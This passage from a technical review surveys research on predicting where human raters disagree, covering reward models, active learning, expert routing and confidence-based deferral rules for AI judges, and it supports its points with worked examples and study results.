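| Hate speech | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Negative emotions | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Positive emotions | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Ambiguous emotions | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
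| Chatbot preferences | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The last column overstates how accurate the forecasts usually are, because it gives the best result from many set-ups on the same test items. Averaged over model sizes, the correlations were between 0.36 and 0.42 for hate speech and between 0.10 and 0.18 for chatbot preferences. DeBERTa-V3 still beat the best prompted model on four of the five tasks. A company that already has several ratings on each of a few thousand items may therefore get better forecasts from a small trained model than from a very large prompted one.

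Chatbot preferences are the exception, because the small models learned almost nothing about which pairs would divide people. One of them, ModernBERT, did better than the language models on a second test, but it may just have learned to predict shares near 50%. For that test, Ni and colleagues built a subset of 200 contested items per task, on which between a third and half of the raters were in the minority. On the contested chatbot pairs, ModernBERT's predicted share was off by 9 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the best language model. A model that answered "50%" every time would never be off by more than 17 points on these items.

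The study's best-known finding, that some reasoning models are worse at predicting disagreement, also comes from this subset. The DeepSeek-R1 models learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. They beat their conventionally tuned counterparts in only 18% of comparisons on the contested items. But asking the conventional models to reason step by step improved their forecasts in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself does not seem to be the problem.

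To look for an explanation, Ni and colleagues read a sample of items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its conventional counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different forecasts. In 85% of them, R1's output focused on the rating guidelines, as if every rater would apply them the same way, while V3's took into account raters with different backgrounds. Forcing the R1 models to reason for longer rarely helped.

The random items are a better test for routing, though, and on them the evidence against the R1 models is weak. The R1 models had higher correlations than their counterparts in 40% of comparisons, which is not a statistically significant difference, and their average correlation on hate speech was slightly higher. Their forecasts may simply be too lopsided on contested items, which would matter more when cases are selected by a fixed threshold than when they are ranked.

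Correlation rose with model size in 73% of the settings, but tended to fall for negative emotions. Adding five worked examples to the prompt improved the forecasts for hate speech but made them worse for chatbot preferences. Because these effects vary by task, a developer needs some items with several human ratings to check a forecaster, even one that needs no training.

### Pairs of chatbot answers

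The causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified may explain why chatbot preferences are so much harder to forecast. They sorted disagreements over pairs from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, into ten categories by cause. A disagreement could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
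| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

Almost any two answers differ in length or layout, so such a difference is a weak sign that raters will disagree. Whether they do depends on how much each rater minds the difference. An insult aimed at a particular group is a much clearer sign. Assigning pairs to categories also takes judgment. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.68 and 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

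Zhang and colleagues then asked whether existing reward models give any sign of these splits. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, so that the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. In the usual design, called Bradley–Terry, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. One might therefore hope that contested pairs would have small gaps between their scores.

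The gap between a standard reward model's scores for two answers is generally a poor predictor of whether raters will disagree about them. One reward model, trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 points apart when preferences diverged, and 1.34 points apart when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. When Zhang and colleagues used a small gap to predict disagreement, all the standard reward models performed slightly worse than chance, with AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49. A small gap is also ambiguous, because it is the right output when everyone agrees that two answers are equally good.

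An AI judge using a popular judging prompt was just as decisive when raters disagreed. It named a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters agreed, 74% of those on which they diverged, and 76% of those on which they had strong opposite preferences. When raters disagreed about whether the chatbot should have refused, the judge chose the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A router therefore cannot rely on such a judge to declare a tie when people are divided.

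The researchers' alternative gives each answer a range of possible scores. The model predicts an average score μ and a spread σ for each answer, and learns from every rater's label instead of only the majority's. Fixed cut-offs turn the difference between two scores into a label. If the difference is under 0.5, the pair is a tie. From 0.5 to 1.5, it is a slight preference, and above that a strong one. To find contested pairs, the researchers compute

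|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

where λ is a weight chosen on separate data, and lower values mean more predicted disagreement. Suppose λ is 1 and the averages are 3 and 2.5. If both spreads are 0.2, the result is 0.1. If both are 1, it is −1.5, so the pair ranks as far more contested even though the gap between the averages is the same.

This method had an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. A second method predicted what share of raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5, and multiplied the shares for 1 and 5. It reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The researchers built both on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first method chose winners as accurately as the ordinary reward models did, while also predicting disagreement. But the forecasts are much weaker than those for retinal images, where Raghu and colleagues' direct model had an AUROC of 0.78.

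The improvement of about 0.16 over standard reward models should also be read with caution, because an AUROC below 0.5 can be useful if the ranking is reversed. Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, scored 0.400 on MultiPref when small gaps between reward scores counted as signs of disagreement. If large gaps counted instead, it would score 0.600, almost as high as the new method. Nobody would have known in advance to reverse the ranking, and the reversal might not work on other data. Still, a fairer comparison would have let the baseline learn whether small or large gaps indicate disagreement.

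Zhang and colleagues also tried their second method on WildBench, a set of real user requests on which AI judges compare chatbots. They ranked the requests by predicted disagreement and read the top 5% (50 requests). In 21 of these, some chatbots complied and others refused, and another eight requests were unclear. WildBench's judge preferred the compliant answer every time. These cases are plausibly contested, but the researchers did not collect new human ratings or read a random 50 requests for comparison, so the test cannot show how many contested cases the method missed or how many requests it wrongly flagged.

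Preferences alone also can't determine the absolute size of a spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, consider models that draw each answer's score from a bell curve with average μ and spread σ. The probability that answer A beats answer B is then Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, A wins 76% of the time. If every average and spread doubles, A still wins 76% of the time, so the two versions can't be told apart from win-or-lose labels, however many are collected.

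Doubling every value leaves the ranking of pairs unchanged, so a router that escalates the top 5% would choose the same ones. A fixed threshold, however, would be meaningless unless something else sets the scale. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the cut-offs for ties and strong preferences do this. Fang and colleagues instead add two coarse labels to each answer, recording whether it passes a low bar and a high bar. They found that without these labels the predicted spread was strongly correlated with the predicted quality, which suggests that the spread was partly measuring quality.

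A more flexible design has not clearly solved the problem. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that draws many possible scores for each answer, and these can form separate clusters. On HelpSteer2, they did so for 55.5% of answers whose helpfulness ratings were at least two points apart, and for 63.2% of those with both high and low ratings. But they also did so for 37.6% of answers whose ratings were within a point of each other.

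About 43% of the answers had ratings at least two points apart. A router that escalated every answer with separate clusters would escalate about 45% of answers, and 53% of those would have ratings at least two points apart. This yes-or-no signal has an AUROC of 0.59. Wang and colleagues found that the model's predicted helpfulness splits were closer to the real ones than a single average split applied to every answer, but for correctness the average split was closer on two of their three measures.

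### When the forecaster knows the raters

The broadest comparison of methods comes from a competition called Learning With Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition, in which 15 teams submitted forecasts for up to four datasets. One task was to predict how raters split on each item, and the other was to predict each rater's label.

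The table gives the distance between predicted and real splits, where lower is better. For the graded scales, this is the earth mover's distance, measured in grades. For the other two datasets, it is based on the total difference between the predicted and real shares. The baseline predicts the most common split in the training data for every item.

| Dataset | Raters in the pool | Best system | Baseline |
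|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, graded 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| Irony in nine languages, yes or no | 506 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, graded −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.98 | 3.23 |
| Whether one text follows from another | 4 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The gains over the baselines, which were deliberately easy to beat, were largest where the same four people had rated everything. For irony, with hundreds of raters, the best system's predicted share was still off by about 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for the baseline. It predicted individual raters' labels wrongly 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always choosing the most common label.

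The three top systems all predicted individual raters' labels first and computed the split from them. The overall winner, Opt-ICL, filled a language model's prompt with as many of a rater's past labels as possible. Those examples improved its predictions considerably, but demographic details had almost no effect. These results support modelling individual raters more strongly than the studies in the previous section do, but only when it is known who will rate the item. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the competition did not test forecasts for new raters, because every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data.

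The two datasets with four raters also included the raters' explanations for their labels, which the leading systems used. A router could learn from explanations of past ratings, but it would have none for an item that nobody has rated yet. One team generated its own explanations by having a language model write 128 for the possible labels of each pair of texts, then measured how many incompatible groups they fell into. An item with more groups was likely to be more ambiguous. This team tied for first place at predicting how raters would split on whether one text follows from another.

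None of these distances measures whether the forecasts rank contested items at the top, which matters most for routing. A system can improve its average distance by forecasting better on items where everyone agrees.

### Tests of newer models

Few tests cover newer models, and most of them measure something other than stated percentages. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on 2,000 Reddit comments. Each model labelled the emotions in each comment 40 times, and the researchers compared the entropy of its answers with the entropy of the human labels. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.24 for these models, and 0.47 for a small RoBERTa model trained on human labels from the same collection.

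These results come from repeated sampling, so they do not show how well the four models would forecast a split if asked directly. The comparison may also favor RoBERTa, since its training data may have included some of the test comments. RoBERTa's advantage was largest on comments on which all the human raters agreed, where the newer models often gave varied answers or settled on a different emotion. A router using the newer models' answers would waste reviews on such comments whenever those answers varied.

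Disagreement between different models may be a better signal. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on texts from 14 political science studies. Three doctoral students, who also wrote the paper, labelled the same texts. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the chance that two randomly drawn model labels differed was 7.5% when the students were unanimous and 25% when they split. In the less reliable studies, it rose from 8.5% to 23.9%.

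The researchers then tested this signal with 165 crowd workers. From each study's 100 texts, they selected the ten with the most agreement between models and the ten with the least. The chance that two crowd labels differed was 14 percentage points higher for the texts with the least model agreement. This is encouraging for routing, because the models' disagreement predicted disagreement in a separate group of people. But the test was easy, because it left out the 80 texts in between, where routing decisions would be hardest.

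Two other recent studies found related patterns. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answering questions about court opinions chose "unknown" or "hard to say" more often when three human raters disagreed about the answer. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports that an AI judge giving yes-or-no ratings scored 0.93 when all five raters agreed, but 0.76 when no label had a majority. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because when the most popular label leads so narrowly, five other raters could easily favor a different one.

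A forecast also depends on the instructions that raters receive. In one of the political science studies, three students judged whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. When the researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, their agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A forecaster trained on the earlier ratings would then predict too much disagreement and would need new ratings before a router could rely on it.

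## What does active learning show about where extra human labels help?

Active learning is a way to choose which items people should label when labelling everything would cost too much. A developer trains a model on a few labelled items, uses it to pick the next batch, pays people to label that batch and retrains the model. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. Researchers have studied these methods for more than thirty years, so there is a long record of where an extra human label is worth paying for.

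In uncertainty sampling, the best-known active learning method, people label the items for which the model's output has the highest entropy. Lewis and Gale introduced it in 1994. If a model gives one post a 55% chance of being offensive and another a 95% chance, a person labels the 55% post. Routing by predicted disagreement would often pick the same posts. Zhang and Çöltekin recommend something similar for collecting training data, with more raters for items that are likely to divide people and fewer for the rest.

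The experiments only partly support that advice, and much depends on what the extra label is for. A label can train a model to judge other items better, or it can improve the estimate for the labeled item itself, and most active learning studies measure only the first effect.

### Why uncertainty sampling can do worse than random choice

In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) write that the usual active learning methods assume that every item has one correct label, that the person asked will supply it without error, and that all labels cost the same. If the first two assumptions hold, high entropy can only mean that the judge has not learned the correct label, and a human label will fix that. Where raters persistently disagree, high entropy may be an accurate prediction of their disagreement. Gruber and colleagues conclude that uncertainty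 sampling is unsuitable for such tasks.

Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé tested this in *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?* (2023), using social media comments that several people had rated on five-point scales. They trained RoBERTa to predict how raters would split on each comment. They scored the predictions mainly by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the predicted split matches the real one and grows as the two differ.

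Uncertainty sampling beat random choice on a question about genocide, where two raters of the same comment gave different answers 37% of the time. It did clearly worse than random choice on a question about whether comments dehumanise people, where two raters differed 69% of the time. It also did worse on that question when the researchers scored only the most popular label, but by a smaller margin.

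To check whether disagreement was the cause, the researchers used a third question, about respect, and compared results on all the comments with results on only those where every rater agreed. When the model received all of a comment's ratings at once, random selection worked better on the full set, while uncertainty sampling worked better on the unanimous comments. When it received one rating at a time, uncertainty sampling did better on the unanimous comments only at first.

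A model that has correctly learned that a post divides people 50–50 will keep assigning it high entropy, so uncertainty sampling will keep choosing it. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) reports this for tweets labelled for moral content. Uncertainty sampling kept requesting labels for tweets that already had some, but the entropy stayed high because the raters disagreed. Early in training, the model's predictions of individual raters' labels got worse.

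### Labelling where the model and the raters differ

Baumler and colleagues' alternative is to compare the model's uncertainty with the uncertainty it ought to have. Their method, Disagreement Aware Active Learning, works as follows:

1. Collect several ratings for each of about 100 randomly chosen items.
2. Use these to train an entropy predictor, which estimates from the text alone how much raters will disagree.
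3. Train the main model, which forecasts the split, on all the labels collected so far.
4. For every item in the pool, calculate |H(f) − h|, where H(f) is the entropy of the main model's forecast and h is the predicted entropy of the raters' labels.
5. Buy one rating for the item with the largest gap, and return to step 3.

In practice they bought ten ratings before each retraining, to save computing time. An item can come up more than once.

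The table works through the four possible cases for a yes-or-no question. A "sure" model forecasts 97–3 and an "unsure" one forecasts 50–50.

| Main model | Predicted raters | Gap (bits) | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Agree, 100–0 | 1.00 | Buy a rating, and one may be enough |
| Sure | Split, 50–50 | 0.81 | Buy several ratings |
| Unsure | Split, 50–50 | 0 | Nothing, since the doubt is justified |
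| Sure | Agree, 100–0 | 0.19 | Little or nothing, since the confidence is justified |

Uncertainty sampling selects posts the model is unsure how to label, whether raters agree or split on them, and ignores posts the model is sure about. Routing by predicted disagreement alone would select posts expected to split raters, whether or not the model is sure of the label. It would collect extra ratings even on posts where the model already correctly forecasts an even split.

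The method misses errors that leave the entropy unchanged. If the model forecasts a 90–10 split and the raters would split 10–90, both entropies are 0.47 bits and the gap is zero, so the method gives no reason to collect a rating even though the model is badly wrong.

The next table shows how many labels the older methods needed to predict how raters would split as well as the new method did, as a multiple of the number the new method used. All three methods requested one rating at a time. "Over" means the older method had not matched the new one by the end of its run.

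| Question | Chance two raters differ | Random choice | Uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising | 0.69 | 1.80 | over 2.32 |
| Respect | 0.52 | 1.25 | over 1.47 |
| Genocide | 0.37 | over 1.25 | over 1.28 |
| Toxicity, up to ten ratings each | 0.52 | over 1.20 | over 1.32 |
| Toxicity, up to five ratings each | 0.52 | over 1.25 | over 1.36 |

On the dehumanising question, the new method needed about 566 labels, compared with 1,022 for random choice. About 300 of the 566 were ratings for the first 100 items, which also helped to train the main model. Baumler and colleagues tried training the entropy predictor on 25, 100 and 200 items and found that 100 was close to the best number. The predictor saved labels even though it was probably rough, like the other forecasts of disagreement from text described in the last section.

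The new method did slightly worse on one dataset, toxicity ratings of comments from Wikipedia discussions. It needed 4% to 11% more labels there to match a version of uncertainty sampling that collected all of a comment's ratings at once. The researchers point out that this dataset had far more ratings per comment than the others. But the gap was larger with five ratings per comment than with ten, so the number of ratings can't be the whole explanation.

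On the toxicity data, the method at first mostly chose new comments on which the model was uncertain and the raters would probably agree. In the second half of training, about two-thirds of the ratings it collected were for comments that already had one, mostly those where its estimate of disagreement was higher than the model's prediction. This order bears directly on Zhang and Çöltekin's advice, because it suggests that extra raters for contested items are worthwhile only after the model has learned the easier items, and only where the model is overconfident.

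Baumler and colleagues did not collect new ratings. They simulated buying each label by drawing it from an existing dataset, whose makers had already checked the labels for quality. In live use, careless ratings would also raise the measured entropy, and the predictor would learn to predict disagreement where there was only noise. The raters were also not very diverse. In the hate speech data, 68% were white, straight and cisgender, a group that only 0.4% of the comments targeted.

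### Which labels teach a model most

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) used images that many people had already labelled, so it could test whether labelling the most disputed items would help a developer who knew exactly how much people disagreed about every item. Seven collections covered subjects such as plankton and tree species, and an eighth consisted of faces whose ages people had guessed.

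Choosing the most disputed images usually gave worse results than choosing at random. The researchers trained models on the seven collections in two ways, once with a single label per image and once with the full split of labels. Accuracy was lower than with random choice in 13 of the 14 comparisons. For the faces, choosing the most disputed images increased the error for all fourteen kinds of model they tried. In a typical case, the average error was 6.33 years with random choice and 6.75 years with the most disputed faces.

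These tests used the raters' actual disagreement, so better predictions of it would not have changed the result. However, the tests were about training models, and a disputed image may be a poor training example but still be one that a person should review.

Paplhám and colleagues also tried choosing the images where the model's forecast was furthest from the real split, but this barely helped either. On the seven collections, it came within 3% of random choice when the models trained on full splits, and was worse than random choice on six of the seven when they trained on single labels. Standard scores that don't require knowing the real split, such as the model's entropy, did better than this method in 79 of 81 comparisons on those collections. The method beat random choice consistently only on the faces.

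The reason is that an item on which a model is very wrong may be unlike anything else in the data, so that correcting it improves nothing else. The value of labelling item x for training is

value(x) = R(D) − E[R(D + (x, y))]

where R is the model's average error over all items, D is the set of labels so far, and the expectation E is over the label y that a person might give. The formula is about every other item as much as about x. Calculating it exactly would mean retraining the model for every candidate item and every possible label, so developers use cheaper scores.

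Findings conflict on which easily computed score is best. In a test on images whose exact uncertainty was known, *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) found that choosing by judge ignorance raised accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing by entropy, and reached the same mid-training performance with 47.8% fewer labels. But in the benchmarks of *probly* (2026), which accompanies a software library for measuring uncertainty, choosing by total uncertainty consistently beat choosing by estimated ignorance. Some of the strongest methods in those benchmarks could capture only lasting disagreement.

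This result is more compatible with the one for disputed images than it seems. A model's estimate of lasting disagreement usually also reflects gaps in what the model has learned, as the retinal study showed. The estimate also tends to be high near the boundary between two labels, where one more example can be informative. The real disagreement among raters has no such link to what the model has yet to learn.

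Where extra labels help also depends on the goal. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that active learning gained most from choosing items on which plausible models disagreed about the top label. If the models all predict "offensive" as the top label but estimate its share of rater labels at anywhere from 60% to 90%, another label probably won't change the verdict, though it could still help a developer who wants to predict how raters will split.

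Active learning on subjective tasks can also fail when some labels are rare. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) reports such a failure on a set of emotion labels. Choosing examples by I(y; p), the measure of ignorance in Lail's equation, concentrated the labeling on rare emotions, and performance collapsed. Choosing by entropy or at random kept performance stable. The test had only three runs per method, and requiring varied batches might have prevented the collapse.

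### Choosing who gives the label

When people disagree, the value of a label also depends on who gives it. van der Meer and colleagues first chose items, at random or by uncertainty, and then chose one rater for each item. They compared four ways of choosing the rater:

- at random
- the person who had most often used the label that was rarest so far
- the person whose past items were least like the new one
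- the person whose labelling history was least like the other available raters'

The method worked best on DICES, a set of 990 chatbot conversations with about 73 human safety ratings each. The best combination used 38% fewer labels than training on the whole dataset and made slightly more accurate forecasts. Ordinary active learning, which collected all the ratings for a conversation at once, used only 0.1% fewer labels.

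Most of that saving came from collecting ratings one at a time instead of 73 at a time, since even choosing raters at random saved 37%. Choosing conversations can't have mattered much, because each round was large enough to include every conversation in the training set. Choosing raters cleverly did improve predictions of the majority label, raising the F1 score from 53 to 63.

Choosing raters made little difference on the other two datasets, where each item had only three or four ratings. The simulation could only use raters who had already rated an item, so there were few to choose from. A company with a large pool of raters might gain more, but van der Meer and colleagues could not test that.

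On the DICES dataset, choosing the rater least like the others improved forecasts for the 10% of raters the model predicted worst, but worsened forecasts of the overall split in votes. Late in training, the labels collected this way showed about the right amount of disagreement for only 17% of conversations, compared with 64% when raters were chosen at random. A developer who deliberately picks dissenters would therefore need to reweight the resulting votes before using them to estimate the split in the wider pool.

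Training a chatbot also involves choosing both which pair of answers to show and which person to ask, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review. A common approach gives each rater a "rationality" score and favours those whose expertise should be most useful. That makes sense if some raters are more careful than others, but it could also treat a person with uncommon values as unreliable.

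### Sending difficult items to experts

An expert's label may be more useful than another crowd worker's if the task has correct answers that take knowledge to find. Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, studied one such task, marking the words in summaries of clinical trials that describe the patients, treatments and outcomes. They trained a model to predict which sentences crowd workers would mark badly, and its predictions correlated with measured difficulty at 0.55 to 0.62.

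Difficulty here means a mismatch between the crowd workers' labels and the experts' labels, or a model's labels where no expert labels existed. It differs from disagreement among the crowd workers, who can all miss the same drug name. The correlation between the two was only 0.30 to 0.34.

The researchers then paid medical experts to mark the treatments again in the 1,000 most difficult summaries and in 1,000 random ones. The table shows how well a model found treatments after training on different mixtures of labels.

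| Training labels | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Crowd labels for all of the roughly 5,000 summaries | 65.3 |
| Expert labels for 1,000 random summaries, crowd labels for the rest | 68.3 |
| Expert labels for the 1,000 most difficult, crowd labels for the rest | 70.3 |
| Expert labels for both sets, crowd labels for the rest | 70.6 |
| Expert labels for 1,000 random summaries only | 67.0 |
| Expert labels for the 1,000 most difficult only | 66.7 |

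Sending the difficult summaries to experts raised the score by two points more than sending random ones. Expert labels for the 600 most difficult summaries brought the score to 68.1, about the same as expert labels for 1,000 random summaries. This is the clearest success for routing in the active learning literature discussed here. The experiment spent $3,000 and collected new labels instead of running a simulation.

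The last two rows help explain the gain. When the model was trained on expert labels alone, it learned slightly less from the difficult summaries than from the random ones. Sending the difficult summaries to experts helped because the crowd had labelled them badly, and the expert labels replaced those mistakes.

Yang and colleagues got nearly as good a result without any expert labels. They kept the crowd labels but gave less weight in training to the sentences with the highest predicted difficulty, which raised the score for treatments from 65.3 to 68.8. Doing the same with predicted disagreement among the crowd workers raised it only to 65.5. For this task, which had correct answers, predicting where the crowd would be wrong was much more useful than predicting where it would be divided. Yang and colleagues did not test whether experts should get the items with the most predicted disagreement.

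### Improving the forecast for one item

Once an AI judge has finished training, the developer wants to know which items' forecasts would improve most if people rated them, whether or not the judge learns anything from the labels. Lail, who works at Composo AI, addresses this with a method that estimates judge ignorance separately from lasting disagreement among raters.

The method treats the judge's forecast as a small number of votes. If the judge forecasts 80–20 and its forecast is worth five labels, the item starts with four votes for one answer and one for the other. Each real label then adds a vote. The number of labels a forecast is worth is called its trust, and a regression estimates it from labels already collected, using clues such as how much the forecast changes when the prompt is reworded and how similar the item is to others that people have labelled. The belief about the split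 is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a beta distribution when there are two answers.

Suppose the judge forecasts a 50–50 split on two posts, and each forecast is worth five labels. Nobody has rated post A. Ten people have rated post B and split five to five. The best estimate for both is 50–50, so both have an entropy of one bit, and a router that used entropy would rank them equally. But the variance of the estimated share is

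m(1 − m) / (λ + n + 1)

where m is the estimated share, λ is the trust and n is the number of labels. For post A, this is 0.25/6, or 0.042. For post B, it is 0.25/16, or 0.016. Put as standard deviations, the share is uncertain by about 20 percentage points for post A and 12.5 for post B.

Dividing the variance by λ + n + 1 again gives the expected reduction in variance from one more label. This reduction is 0.0069 for post A and 0.0010 for post B, so it is about seven times as large for post A. The two posts have nearly the same expected disagreement, so the difference comes from how much is already known about each.

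In the earlier experiment with biased dice, the two estimates measured different things, as they should. Estimated ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and 0.08 with the true spread of the rolls. Estimated disagreement had correlations of −0.12 with error and 0.45 with the true spread. The judge's stated confidence was a useless guide to its accuracy, averaging 91 out of 100 when the judge had no information about a die and 15 when a detailed description had made its forecasts almost perfect.

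The test on real disagreement used 3,113 items from ChaosNLI, each with 100 human labels. Lail revealed between zero and ten labels per item, used different rules to choose a tenth of the items for more labels, and measured how much closer the forecasts came to the split among a held-out half of the labels. The table gives the total error that each rule removed.

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
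|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's forecast | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing items by ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by the entropy of the judge's forecast. That entropy predicts how much raters will disagree, so this was in effect a test of routing by predicted disagreement, which did no better than random choice. The test was hard because ChaosNLI's items are borderline and the judge's forecasts were poor. The score also improved only when estimates of the split improved, so a rule that found the most contested items would have gained nothing if the extra labels just confirmed the judge's forecasts.

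The result for ignorance is weaker than it looks from the headline figure. Its lead over entropy has a 95% interval of 1.7 to 11.9 units and disappeared at smaller budgets. This comparison was also one of several. Lail's planned main test used a related score, the value of one more label. That score removed 12.7 units, and its lead over entropy was inconclusive.

Choosing the items with the fewest labels, which requires no statistical model, worked as well as choosing items by estimated ignorance. The regression gave nearly every forecast the same weight, equivalent to about five labels, so the estimates of ignorance differed mainly because some items already had more labels than others.

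*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also supports spreading labels widely. It examines how much seeing some raters' votes improves a forecast of the others'. On one collection of emotion labels, one additional vote reduced the forecast's error by 0.583 nats (a unit of information), and the next vote reduced it by only 0.221. The benefit shrank similarly in two other collections. Spreading a fixed budget over many items beat concentrating it on fewer at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was significant at 14 of them.

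Neither simple rule helps a router choose among new items. These all have zero labels, so choosing those with the fewest would amount to choosing at random. Lail's method could rank them only by the judge's forecast and by how far to trust it. Lail notes that if the trust is also the same for every item, ranking by ignorance gives nearly the same order as ranking by entropy.

The method would therefore have an advantage at this stage only if the judge forecasts some kinds of item much better than others and the regression can identify which. In simulations where trust varied widely, choosing by entropy was almost as bad as choosing at random, and Lail's method came close to the best possible choice. But those simulations assumed that the method's model of the judge was correct. Lail knows of no public dataset that could settle the question, because it would need many human labels per item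 and items that vary in how familiar they are to the judge.

Lail advises sending experts the items on which the judge lacks information, rather than those on which experts genuinely disagree. That is sound advice for gathering information, but a case that more labels cannot settle may still need someone with the authority to decide it.

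## How well does routing by an AI judge's confidence work?

The main alternative to routing by predicted disagreement is to escalate the items that an AI judge is most likely to get wrong, usually estimated from the judge's confidence. Researchers have tested this approach much more thoroughly than routing by predicted disagreement, and it has produced gains on questions with correct answers. A developer therefore has little reason to predict disagreement unless doing so finds cases that confidence-based routing misses.

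### The deferral rule

The rule behind this approach compares two expected losses. The router should escalate an item when

L × P(AI wrong) > L × P(person wrong) + c

where L is the cost of a wrong verdict and c is the cost of a review. Suppose a wrong verdict costs $10 and a review costs $1. If the AI judge has a 30% chance of being wrong about a post and a reviewer has a 15% chance, the AI's verdict costs $3.00 on average and the reviewer's costs $1.50 + $1.00 = $2.50, so the router escalates. If the AI's chance of error is only 20%, its verdict costs $2.00 and the router keeps it.

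Even when the judge is unsure, a review is worthwhile only if the reviewer is more accurate by enough to justify the cost. If the first post is hard for everyone and the reviewer has a 25% chance of being wrong, the review costs $3.50 in total, so the router should keep the AI's verdict despite its 30% chance of error.

C. K. Chow worked out the simplest version of this rule in 1957, for machines that read characters, and developed it further in 1970. In this version, called the reject option, declining an item carries a fixed penalty, and the machine declines when its expected loss from answering exceeds that penalty. In 2018 Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced learning to defer, which takes the person's errors into account and trains the model to leave people the items they handle better than it does. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag introduced a training method that provably approaches the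 best such rule as the amount of data grows.

The rule gives little reason to escalate contested cases. Suppose 60% of raters would call a post offensive and the AI judge says "offensive". If the majority view counts as correct, the AI is right and a single reviewer has a 40% chance of being wrong. If the view of a randomly chosen rater counts as correct, the AI is wrong 40% of the time and a single reviewer is wrong 48% of the time. The router keeps the AI's verdict either way. Escalating such a case is justified only if the loss includes something besides a wrong label, such as the harm of overruling a large minority without considering its reasons.

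### Guaranteeing a level of agreement

In practice the router doesn't know how likely the AI is to be wrong, and judges are often overconfident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, deal with this by using human labels to decide how much confidence is enough. The developer chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and the judge gives verdicts only when its confidence is above a threshold that meets the target. The method has three steps:

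1. The developer shows the judge five pairs of answers with one annotator's choices, then asks it to predict that annotator's choice on a new pair. The developer repeats this with examples from four other annotators and averages the predicted probabilities. The answer with the higher average is the verdict, and that average is the judge's confidence.
2. The developer takes a calibration set of about 500 pairs with human labels and tries a very high threshold, then gradually lowers it. At each threshold, a formula gives an upper bound on how often the accepted verdicts disagree with people. The developer stops before the bound exceeds the target.
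3. A cheap judge, Mistral-7B, sees every pair first. GPT-3.5 takes the pairs that it declines, and GPT-4 takes the pairs that GPT-3.5 declines. Each judge has its own threshold, set using the calibration pairs that reach it. Pairs that GPT-4 declines get no verdict, so a company could send them to people.

The upper bound in the second step accounts for the possibility that the observed disagreement is low by chance. Suppose the developer wants at most 10% disagreement, and a single judge's confidence is above the threshold on 100 calibration pairs. If the judge disagrees with people on five pairs, the bound is about 9% and the threshold passes. If it disagrees on six, the bound is just over 10% and the threshold fails. With a sample this size, the observed disagreement rate has to be about half the permitted rate.

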